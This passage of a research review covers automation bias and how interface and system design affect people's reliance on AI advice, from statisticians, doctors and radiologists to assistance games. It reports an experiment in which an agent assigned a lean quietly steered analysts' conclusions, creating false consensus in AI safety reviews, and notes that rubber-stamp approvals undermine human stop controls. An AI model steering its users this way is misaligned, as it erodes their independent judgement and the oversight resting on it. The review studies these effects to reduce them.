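After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

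An older experiment that didn't involve AI had a similar result. As The Transmitter describes it, researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents who had seven to nine years of experience on average. The listed price still swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while the professionals mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their own judgement.

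The analysts' silence about the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception. Someone asked why they used difference-in-differences will normally give a reason for the method without mentioning who suggested it. An analyst persuaded by the agent can also fairly call the conclusion their own. The 15% figure matters mainly to people who read the report later, because a written justification won't show them how much of the analysis the agent decided.

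The trial cannot separate analysts who found the agent's argument convincing from those who simply went along with it, because both would choose the agent's option and both might repeat its argument when asked why. Only going along is deference in the strict sense, since a persuaded person has used their own judgement. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that many went along, though people can also be convinced silently. An experiment could help separate the two by having some agents name their preferred option without arguing for it. If people followed those agents just as often, persuasion could not explain much.

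Persuasion would be only slightly more comforting an explanation than going along. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option, so a persuaded analyst had usually heard only one side. Had the coin landed the other way, most analysts would have accepted the opposite conclusion. Going along can be sensible for an individual busy analyst, because either option is defensible and arguing takes time.

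The harm is greater when many analysts use the same model. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, and an agent with no assigned lean chose the same combination in 91% of runs. If twenty teams used that agent and mostly followed it, they would tend to reach the same conclusion, and a reader might mistake their agreement for twenty independent confirmations. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* ("AI quietly leads experts astray"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus and of a loss of independence in AI safety reviews.

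### What the agent gave in return

The same article reports large benefits from using the agent. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The trial did not randomise who used AI, because its coin flips set what the agent favoured and all 50 participants had an agent. Some of the gap may come from differences between the people who worked with AI and those who worked without it. Still, the gap in serious flaws is so large that the agent probably did prevent many errors. An organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might get more varied conclusions but also more flawed analyses.

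The trial has several limits, most of which Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. They told the agent to take a side, which may have made it argue more strongly than an ordinary agent would. The trial used only one task, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The team registered its plan for analysing the results only after 17 participants had started.

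Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because only about 28 of the 200 analytical decisions went against the agent, so even a fairly strong protective effect would be hard to detect. The trial also had no novices for comparison. If people without training in statistics would have followed the agent, say, 98% of the time, the experts' 86% would reflect some protection.

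The researchers suggest that agents point out judgement calls as they arise, and either give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. They also advise organisations to decide which choices need a person's own judgement and to allow time for it, because a signature is becoming weaker evidence that the signer made an independent judgement. Turner, a data scientist trying to apply this advice, would give the agent standing instructions to list such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

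### Doctors who had trained to use AI

Skill is more likely to protect against deference in diagnosis, because there is a right answer and a doctor may know it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

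Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Alongside their usual resources, they could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

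| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the three flawed cases. Only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors didn't affect the rest, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 40 points among the doctors who consulted it.

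So 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. The training may still have helped, but every participant had it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from the second group missing out on help rather than being misled.

The training taught doctors that models make mistakes, but did not tell them which answers were wrong. A later trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave that kind of information to half of its 72 AI-trained doctors. These doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of doctors who saw only the recommendations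 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of that gain may have come from following the traffic light, in which case the other models corrected ChatGPT's errors.

Doctors may also fail to notice that a system has become unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

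Neely correctly concludes that the physicians did not reliably override the machine, but they scored 58%, well above the 0% they would have scored by always following it. They rejected most of the bad answers individually, yet most physicians did not report that the system was failing. In the last stage, the group that had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first, though with so few people the difference may be chance. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

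### Radiologists at three levels of experience

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each scan, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of scans that each group rated correctly.

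| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so those results alone would hide most of the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group rated more than twice as many scans correctly as the inexperienced group, but still got more than half the scans wrong.

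Judging by the table, experience also seems to have helped radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If it had only made them more sceptical, the very experienced group would have rejected more right suggestions too, and they did not. If every correct rating with a right suggestion counts as following good advice, and every wrong rating with a wrong suggestion counts as following bad advice, then d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, is about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. These figures are rough, because a radiologist may give a wrong rating that differs from the suggested one.

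Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare aided with unaided reading. Readers may therefore have done worse with wrong suggestions partly because they lacked the help of a right one. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the figures show how people react to errors rather than how many errors to expect in a clinic.

Radiologists can also look less carefully when a system fails to flag a cancer, an error of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly treated the scan as clear. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This weakens the case that skill protects people, because a radiologist can't recognise a tumour in a part of the scan they barely looked at.

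Skilled people also have more to lose from a poor assistant. The Transmitter describes an earlier study of 50 mammogram readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result makes sense. The best readers already find most of what such a system can show them, so they gain little when it is right and can still be misled when it is wrong.

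### Experts who ignore good advice

Professionals also reject advice that would have helped them. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment that varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both drew on the same scan. A radiologist who makes both mistakes can be too slow to accept the AI's corrections and too confident when it agrees.

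In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with the model did hardly better than those without it and far worse than the model alone, which may be another example of under-reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median of three years in practice, and that just over half were fully qualified and the rest were residents. Those with the model saved less than a minute per case, which could be due to chance. The doctors may have discounted good answers, but they may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

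Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Doctors have also been found to follow flawed advice, and the same doctor can do both. Experts who are confident in their own reading are slow to change a diagnosis they have already reached, but a suggestion that arrives earlier can shape what they look for. Warning experts to be more sceptical would make them even slower to change a diagnosis.

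### Decisions about security

In security work, the relevant experience may be with AI itself. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that gives wary people a little knowledge of AI could therefore make some of them more prone to over-reliance. But the participants were members of the public, so the experiment measured familiarity with AI, not skill in security work.

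*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can lower the risk. That is plausible, but the academy selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before any training began. The paper also notes that more senior officers can cause harm by choosing a flawed system or a bad way of using it, however careful the operator is.

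### Which kinds of skill helped

Knowledge of the case itself has the best support as a protection against deference. The evidence includes the mammogram results and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists. In the simulation, the odds of automation bias at the higher level of training were 0.09 times those at the lower level. If half of the junior trainees' decisions showed the bias, about 8% of the senior trainees' decisions would. The sample was small and the cases were written descriptions instead of scans, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

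That last finding may explain why expertise seemed to help radiologists more than it helped the analysts. An experienced radiologist can compare a suggested rating with the scan. An analyst can check whether the agent's code is correct, but has no way to check that yield per hectare is the right measure. Choosing a measure requires a settled view of the study's purpose, and these analysts were new to farming. An agricultural economist with firm opinions about measuring farm productivity might have been much harder to sway, but the trial did not select participants for that kind of knowledge.

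How experts work may matter as much as what they know. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with different levels of data-science expertise thought aloud while completing a company's hiring assessment with the same AI agent. People who handed more work to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Those with greater expertise tended to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. They finished less as a result, so an employer who counted only finished tasks would rate them below people who checked less.

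General training about AI has weaker support, because no trial described here randomly assigned professionals to receive it or go without. The evidence on professional skill as a whole is also thin. Most of these experiments had 20 to 50 participants, and researchers usually planted far more errors than a good system makes. Even experts may stop looking for mistakes when a system rarely makes them, and their skill can fade if they use it for a long time. It would help to run the coin-flip experiment with novices, methodologists and subject specialists, and to give them all some decisions that have a right answer and some that don't.

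## Designing what the person sees and when

An employer can change a screen faster than it can train an expert. The employer can ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's, move the advice, add a pause, or display the machine's reasons, evidence or confidence. Most of these measures aim to make people follow wrong advice less often. Many also make people follow right advice less often, so a designer needs to compare the two effects.

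### When a safeguard does more harm than good

Suppose a machine is right on a share a of cases. A person adopts a share r of its right advice and a share w of its wrong advice without checking, and otherwise decides alone, with accuracy q. The share of cases that the two get right together is

a[r + (1 − r)q] + (1 − a)(1 − w)q

The person and the machine succeed as a pair if the person either adopts correct advice or reaches the right answer alone. Only the second is possible when the machine is wrong.

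In a hypothetical case, a person working alone is right half the time, and a confirmation step cuts w from 60% to 40% and r from 95% to 85%.

| Machine's accuracy | Pair without the step | Pair with the step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.75% | 61.25% | +2.5 |
| 70% | 74.25% | 73.75% | −0.5 |
| 95% | 93.63% | 89.38% | −4.25 |

The step cuts w by twice as much as r, but a good machine gives far more right advice than wrong. If q is 50%, the step does harm once the machine is right more than two thirds of the time. Skilled people lose less by ignoring good advice, so if q is 80%, the step helps until the machine's accuracy reaches about 89%. Even with a machine that is right 95% of the time and a q of 50%, the step still helps if mistakes on the cases the machine gets wrong do more than 9.5 times as much harm as mistakes on the others.

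As machines improve, the most useful measures are therefore those that lower w and leave r alone.

### Asking for the person's answer first

A designer can require people to enter an answer before the advice appears and then let them change their answer, as many experiments do. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people also had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to make sure they had read the advice.

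Answering before seeing the AI's answer seems to protect people from deferring to it mainly when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. This helps only if people tend to be right when they feel confident. Someone who is confident and wrong becomes harder to correct, which may be one reason people in Berger and colleagues' datasets so often kept wrong answers.

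Recording an answer before seeing the machine's takes people nearly as long as working without the machine. An organisation that doesn't have time for this on every case could require it on a random sample, which would still show how often people and the machine disagree. If people answer within a second or two, or enter the same answer every time, they are no longer making an independent judgement.

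### Where the advice appears

Many products do the opposite and put the AI's summary above the material it summarises. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the position matters. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Each person read the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and people rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

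On average, a summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. A summary had more influence than the reviews in 27 to 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only about 16%. Asking users whether a summary affected them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

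The experiment measured influence rather than error, because how much someone likes a dog leash has no correct answer. The researchers' summaries were also more one-sided than real ones. But everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, whereas a real shopper may stop at the summary and never see the reviews that could correct it. Putting the summary last means people spend the reading time it was supposed to save. A company can check its own design by recording how many users open the source.

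### Making people stop and think

Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting advice. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI suggested swaps and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

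| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. If these rates held for a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. That threshold is very rough, because small changes in the averages would move it.

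Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. A designer therefore has little reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would add 50 minutes to a day of 100 cases.

The forcing designs were also unpopular, and people found them more complex. Those who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily end up with the one that protects users least. When answers had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly on the meals where the AI was wrong.

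When people have to request the AI's suggestion or wait for it, they may click for it as soon as a case opens or do something else during the wait. The extra step then takes time without making them think.

### Explanations that people can check

The 2024 meta-analysis found no average benefit from explanations, which designers had hoped would help people spot a machine's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 people in each condition judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a program that was right 84% of the time. On the beer reviews, people who saw the program's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced it were right 88% of the time. Explanations of the program's answer made people more accurate when the program was right, but on the beer reviews and a set of law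 school admission questions, they made people less accurate when it was wrong. In the formula, they raised both r and w.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If so, an explanation should help only when checking it is much easier than doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of them real. An AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 people in the first study, the AI also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the exit was wrong.

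The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them through a large maze is slow.

The two sets of results are compatible. People can check a path through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a highlighted word shows them what influenced a program, not whether its answer is right. The form of an explanation also mattered in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people predicted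 incomes and repeat offending.

In a further test, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw this version. Even if one person in ten would still have followed the AI, there is about a one in five chance that a group that small would include no one who did. The design also has limited use outside the laboratory, because software that can detect an illegal step could avoid taking it.

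Explanations take time to read, and they can persuade people without informing them. An organisation can test for this by planting known errors in the machine's advice and comparing how often people accept right and wrong advice with and without the explanation. If the explanation leads people to accept more of both, it is only making the machine more convincing.

### Showing the evidence

Another option is to put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a fact-checking task. An AI judged eight claims true or false, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The 208 participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

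People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, but neither changed these rates detectably. The explanations did lead people to read less. Only 55% or 57% of people with an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one. The explanations may simply have saved time here, but the same drop in reading would be a bad sign in a system whose explanations are less faithful to the documents.

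Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to the evidence, so their experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, which made it an easy choice. There is better support for the finding that most people will open evidence if it is one click away. In earlier studies, only 10 to 28% clicked on links to outside sources.

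The participants had up to five minutes for each claim, which is more than many jobs allow. They did not know where the documents came from, and some treated the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. If the AI also chooses the documents, even a careful reader may only confirm what a one-sided selection supports.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes almost no time to read, and it can help people decide which advice to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that displayed its confidence. Accuracy rose by 20% (confidence interval 18% to 23%) when the scores were calibrated and by only 2% (0% to 4%) when they were not. High scores led people to accept wrong advice, and miscalibrated low scores led them to reject right advice. This may help explain why confidence displays made no difference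 on average in the meta-analysis, since an average can combine results from calibrated and miscalibrated scores.

Users seldom notice when an AI's confidence scores don't match its accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people followed wrong advice 41% of the time when the AI was overconfident and 28% of the time when it was well calibrated. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

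The organisation has to check the system's confidence scores itself. If the system has marked 200 answers as 90% certain, about 180 of them should be right. If only 150 were, the score is misleading, and people who rely on it are making a reasonable mistake. The organisation needs a record of outcomes to make this check, and should repeat it after each software update. Even a perfectly calibrated score may not help people choose which cases to check, because a system that is right 80% of the time could display 80% on every case.

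### Letting the system withhold advice

A system can also withhold advice on some decisions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, people answered, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI displayed "No advice available". The researchers compared how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

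Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% accepted advice from the selective AI and 38% from the AI that always advised. Among the rest, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. Before the selective AI first withheld advice, self-rated experts accepted advice about equally often from both AIs. Afterwards, acceptance appeared to fall among those who always received advice and to hold steady among those with the selective AI, who also reported less mental effort.

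The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, and the researchers withheld its advice at random. The results therefore show how withholding advice affects people's willingness to accept it, but not whether it protects them from mistakes. If experts become more willing to accept advice in general, they may also accept more of the wrong advice an AI still gives.

A real system would withhold advice on the cases where it is least accurate. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 cases, but does no better than a coin toss on 20 of them. If it withholds advice on those 20, it is right on 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. The person must then decide the 20 hardest cases alone, which helps only if they do better on them without the advice. The screen should also show clearly that no advice is being given, because people may otherwise assume that all is well.

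### Warning people about errors

The easiest measure is to tell people, in one sentence, that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026). Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on samples with the same mix of cells.

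The table shows how often people misclassified those samples while the AI was on.

| Experiment | No warning | With warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students, told "80% correct" | 29% | 20% | – |
| 175 students, told "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | – |
| 198 people online, general warning | 30% | 17% | – |
| 243 people online, general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The first two rows come from one experiment, which worded the same information in two ways. "20% wrong" seemed to work better, but the difference was not statistically significant. "20% wrong" did significantly better than no information, though only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

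The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Over 80% of the people with AI said they had noticed mistakes, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still made far more errors than people without AI. Knowing how often the AI was wrong evidently did not make them check each sample closely enough.

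The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. People who had received no warning then misclassified 24% of the same kind of sample, while those who had been warned misclassified 15% and those who had never had AI misclassified 6%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI.

The warnings did not visibly make people worse at using correct advice, since all groups did about equally well on the samples the AI got right. But most of those samples were easy, so anyone who doubted the AI could quickly see that it was right. On harder tasks, a warning might lead people to reject more correct advice. A warning has failed if people can repeat it but override the AI no more often on errors planted as a test.

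### Making the case for both options

A system can set out the best case for each option instead of recommending an answer. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes a proposal by Miller in which the AI supplies evidence for and against a person's ideas and explains the trade-offs, and the person draws the conclusion. This seems well suited to the problem Herdağdelen and colleagues found among statisticians, who usually heard an argument for only one of two defensible methods.

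*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested a limited version. In a pilot, the program highlighted the words that made a review look positive or negative. People were less inclined to accept wrong recommendations than when it explained only its own answer, but they were not more accurate overall. The main study added a version that gave reasons for the second answer only when the program's confidence was low, below about 89% on the reviews. People agreed with the program less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate than with a confidence score alone. The researchers suggest that people still struggled to tell when the program was confident but wrong.

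This is weak evidence against having the program argue both sides, because it still recommended an answer and every question had a correct answer. Arguing both sides may work better where both options are defensible. Repeating the coin-flip experiment with agents that had to argue for both methods would show whether the agents' lean still swayed the analysts as much.

Arguments for both options take longer to read than an argument for one, and they can mislead when the options are not equally good. If a machine is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a persuasive argument for the answer it rejected will support the wrong answer 95% of the time. The order may also matter, as it did with the product summaries. A designer can randomise which argument comes first and check whether people choose the option argued for first more than half the time.

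### Choosing among the measures

For a machine that is nearly always right, calibrated confidence scores and readily available evidence are the best places to start, because they can direct people's attention without making them doubt everything. Cognitive forcing suits weaker machines and decisions where following wrong advice is unusually harmful. The figures below come from tasks too different to rank the measures by effect size, and few of the experiments measured all three outcomes.

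| Measure | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Fell, in results pooled with other forcing steps | Probably fell a little | Nearly a full judgement per case |
| Summary after the source | Not tested, but the summary had less influence | Not tested, but the summary had less influence | Reading the source |
| Request or wait for advice | Fell from 64% to 48%, pooled with answering first | Probably fell a little | A click or 30 seconds per case |
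| Explanation | Often rose, but fell on hard tasks when errors were easy to see | Often rose | Reading the explanation |
| Evidence beside the answer | 36%, with no comparison group | 73%, with no comparison group | Up to five minutes per claim |
| Calibrated confidence score | 28%, against 41% with overconfident scores | Fell when scores were wrongly low | A few seconds |
| Withholding some advice | Not tested | Rose by 15 points among self-rated experts, with no clear change among others | Deciding some cases alone |
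| Warning of errors | Fell clearly in two of three experiments | No visible change on easy cases | A few seconds, once |
| Case for both options | Fell compared with a one-sided explanation | Fell compared with a one-sided explanation | Reading two arguments |

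## Building a system that is unsure what the person wants

Interface measures try to make people think harder about a machine's recommendation. Designers can also make the machine itself unsure what the person wants, which gives it a reason to ask before acting and to learn from the person's responses. How much this helps depends on how much the person's answers and actions reveal about what they want.

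### Act, ask or wait

Suppose an email program detects that a message may be about a meeting and can put the meeting in the user's calendar. An entry that the user wants is worth 10 units, and an unwanted one costs 20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The program can also ask first, which costs the user 2 units of attention and brings a true answer, and then add the entry only if the user wants it. If p is the probability that the user wants the entry, the expected utilities are

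Act: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Ask: 10p − 2

Wait: 0

The program should wait when p is below 0.2, ask when p is from 0.2 to 0.9, and act when p is above 0.9, because 30p − 20 is then more than 10p − 2. If it could not ask, it would wait when p is below 0.67 and act when p is above 0.67.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used this reasoning in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate from the text of each message how likely the user was to want the calendar. Based on that estimate, it waited, asked or acted. Users could set the values or the two thresholds that separated these responses. If someone ignored a question, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

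In general, if a wanted action adds value b, an unwanted one subtracts h and a question subtracts c, the system should ask when p lies between c/b and 1 − c/h. The table shows how the thresholds move when one number in the example changes.

| Change | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A question costs 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A question costs 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A question costs 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
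| An unwanted action costs 200 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| An unwanted action costs 3, because it is easy to undo | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When the penalty for interrupting rises, the system asks less, so it waits more often and acts without permission more often. Once the penalty for a question exceeds about 6.7 units, asking is never the best option. But Horvitz points out that unwanted actions also do more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the penalty is 5 for a question and 40 for an unwanted action, the threshold for acting is 0.875 instead of 0.75. LookOut also timed its offers according to message length, since users wanted more time to read long messages before anything happened.

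All these thresholds assume a true answer. If the user clicks "yes" without reading half the time and otherwise answers truthfully, asking is worth

10p − 20 × 0.5 × (1 − p) − 2 = 20p − 12

and is the best option only when p is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the user clicks "yes" without thinking more than 70% of the time, the program should never ask. A program that doesn't know about the habit will keep asking and will treat empty approvals as real ones, a weakness it shares with any machine that relies on a person to stop it.

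### Deciding which questions are worth asking

LookOut had only one goal to consider, but language models make similar calculations possible for requests that nobody listed in advance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that does this. A language model proposes a few readings of the user's request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, the system simulates the answers that a user with each reading in mind would give, and estimates how good its next action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

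Many earlier systems ask whichever question would most reduce their uncertainty. This can waste the user's time, because the answer may be informative without changing what the system does. For example, asking for someone's favourite meeting time is pointless if only one slot is free.

One test used simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked, so part of its advantage must come from how it used the answers.

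In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer, just as the threshold for acting falls when mistakes are easy to undo. Ordinary reasoning models asked for very little clarification when their reasoning effort was set above low, and their accuracy didn't consistently improve. Language models played all the users in the test. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another.

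### The assistance game

Building a house or writing a program involves thousands of choices, and each one may reveal something about the person's goal. An assistance game is a model of such a task in which a person and a machine act in the same world and share one goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start. The table lists the parts of the game, using the example of a person and a program building a house.

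| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | s | Which blocks are where |
| Person's action | aᴴ | Placing or breaking a block |
| Machine's action | aᴿ | Placing or breaking a block |
| Hidden goal | θ | The plan of the house, which only the person can see |
| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | A point for each step towards the plan, minus a point for each step away |
| Discount factor | γ | How much a point counts if it comes one step later |

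The game also needs a rule for how actions change the world, and starting probabilities for the possible goals. Each player follows a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy can depend on θ, while the machine's can depend only on what has happened so far. The two policies together earn the joint expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

which is the average total reward over all the goals the person might have, with later rewards discounted. Both players try to make J as large as possible.

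Alan Fern and colleagues proposed an early version of the assistance game in 2014 that treated the person as part of the machine's surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player who can choose to teach the machine. Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

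The older name for assistance games comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour. Such a program might learn from someone's morning routine that they want coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is always to get the person what they want, and it uses what it learns about coffee to do that.

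### How actions reveal the goal

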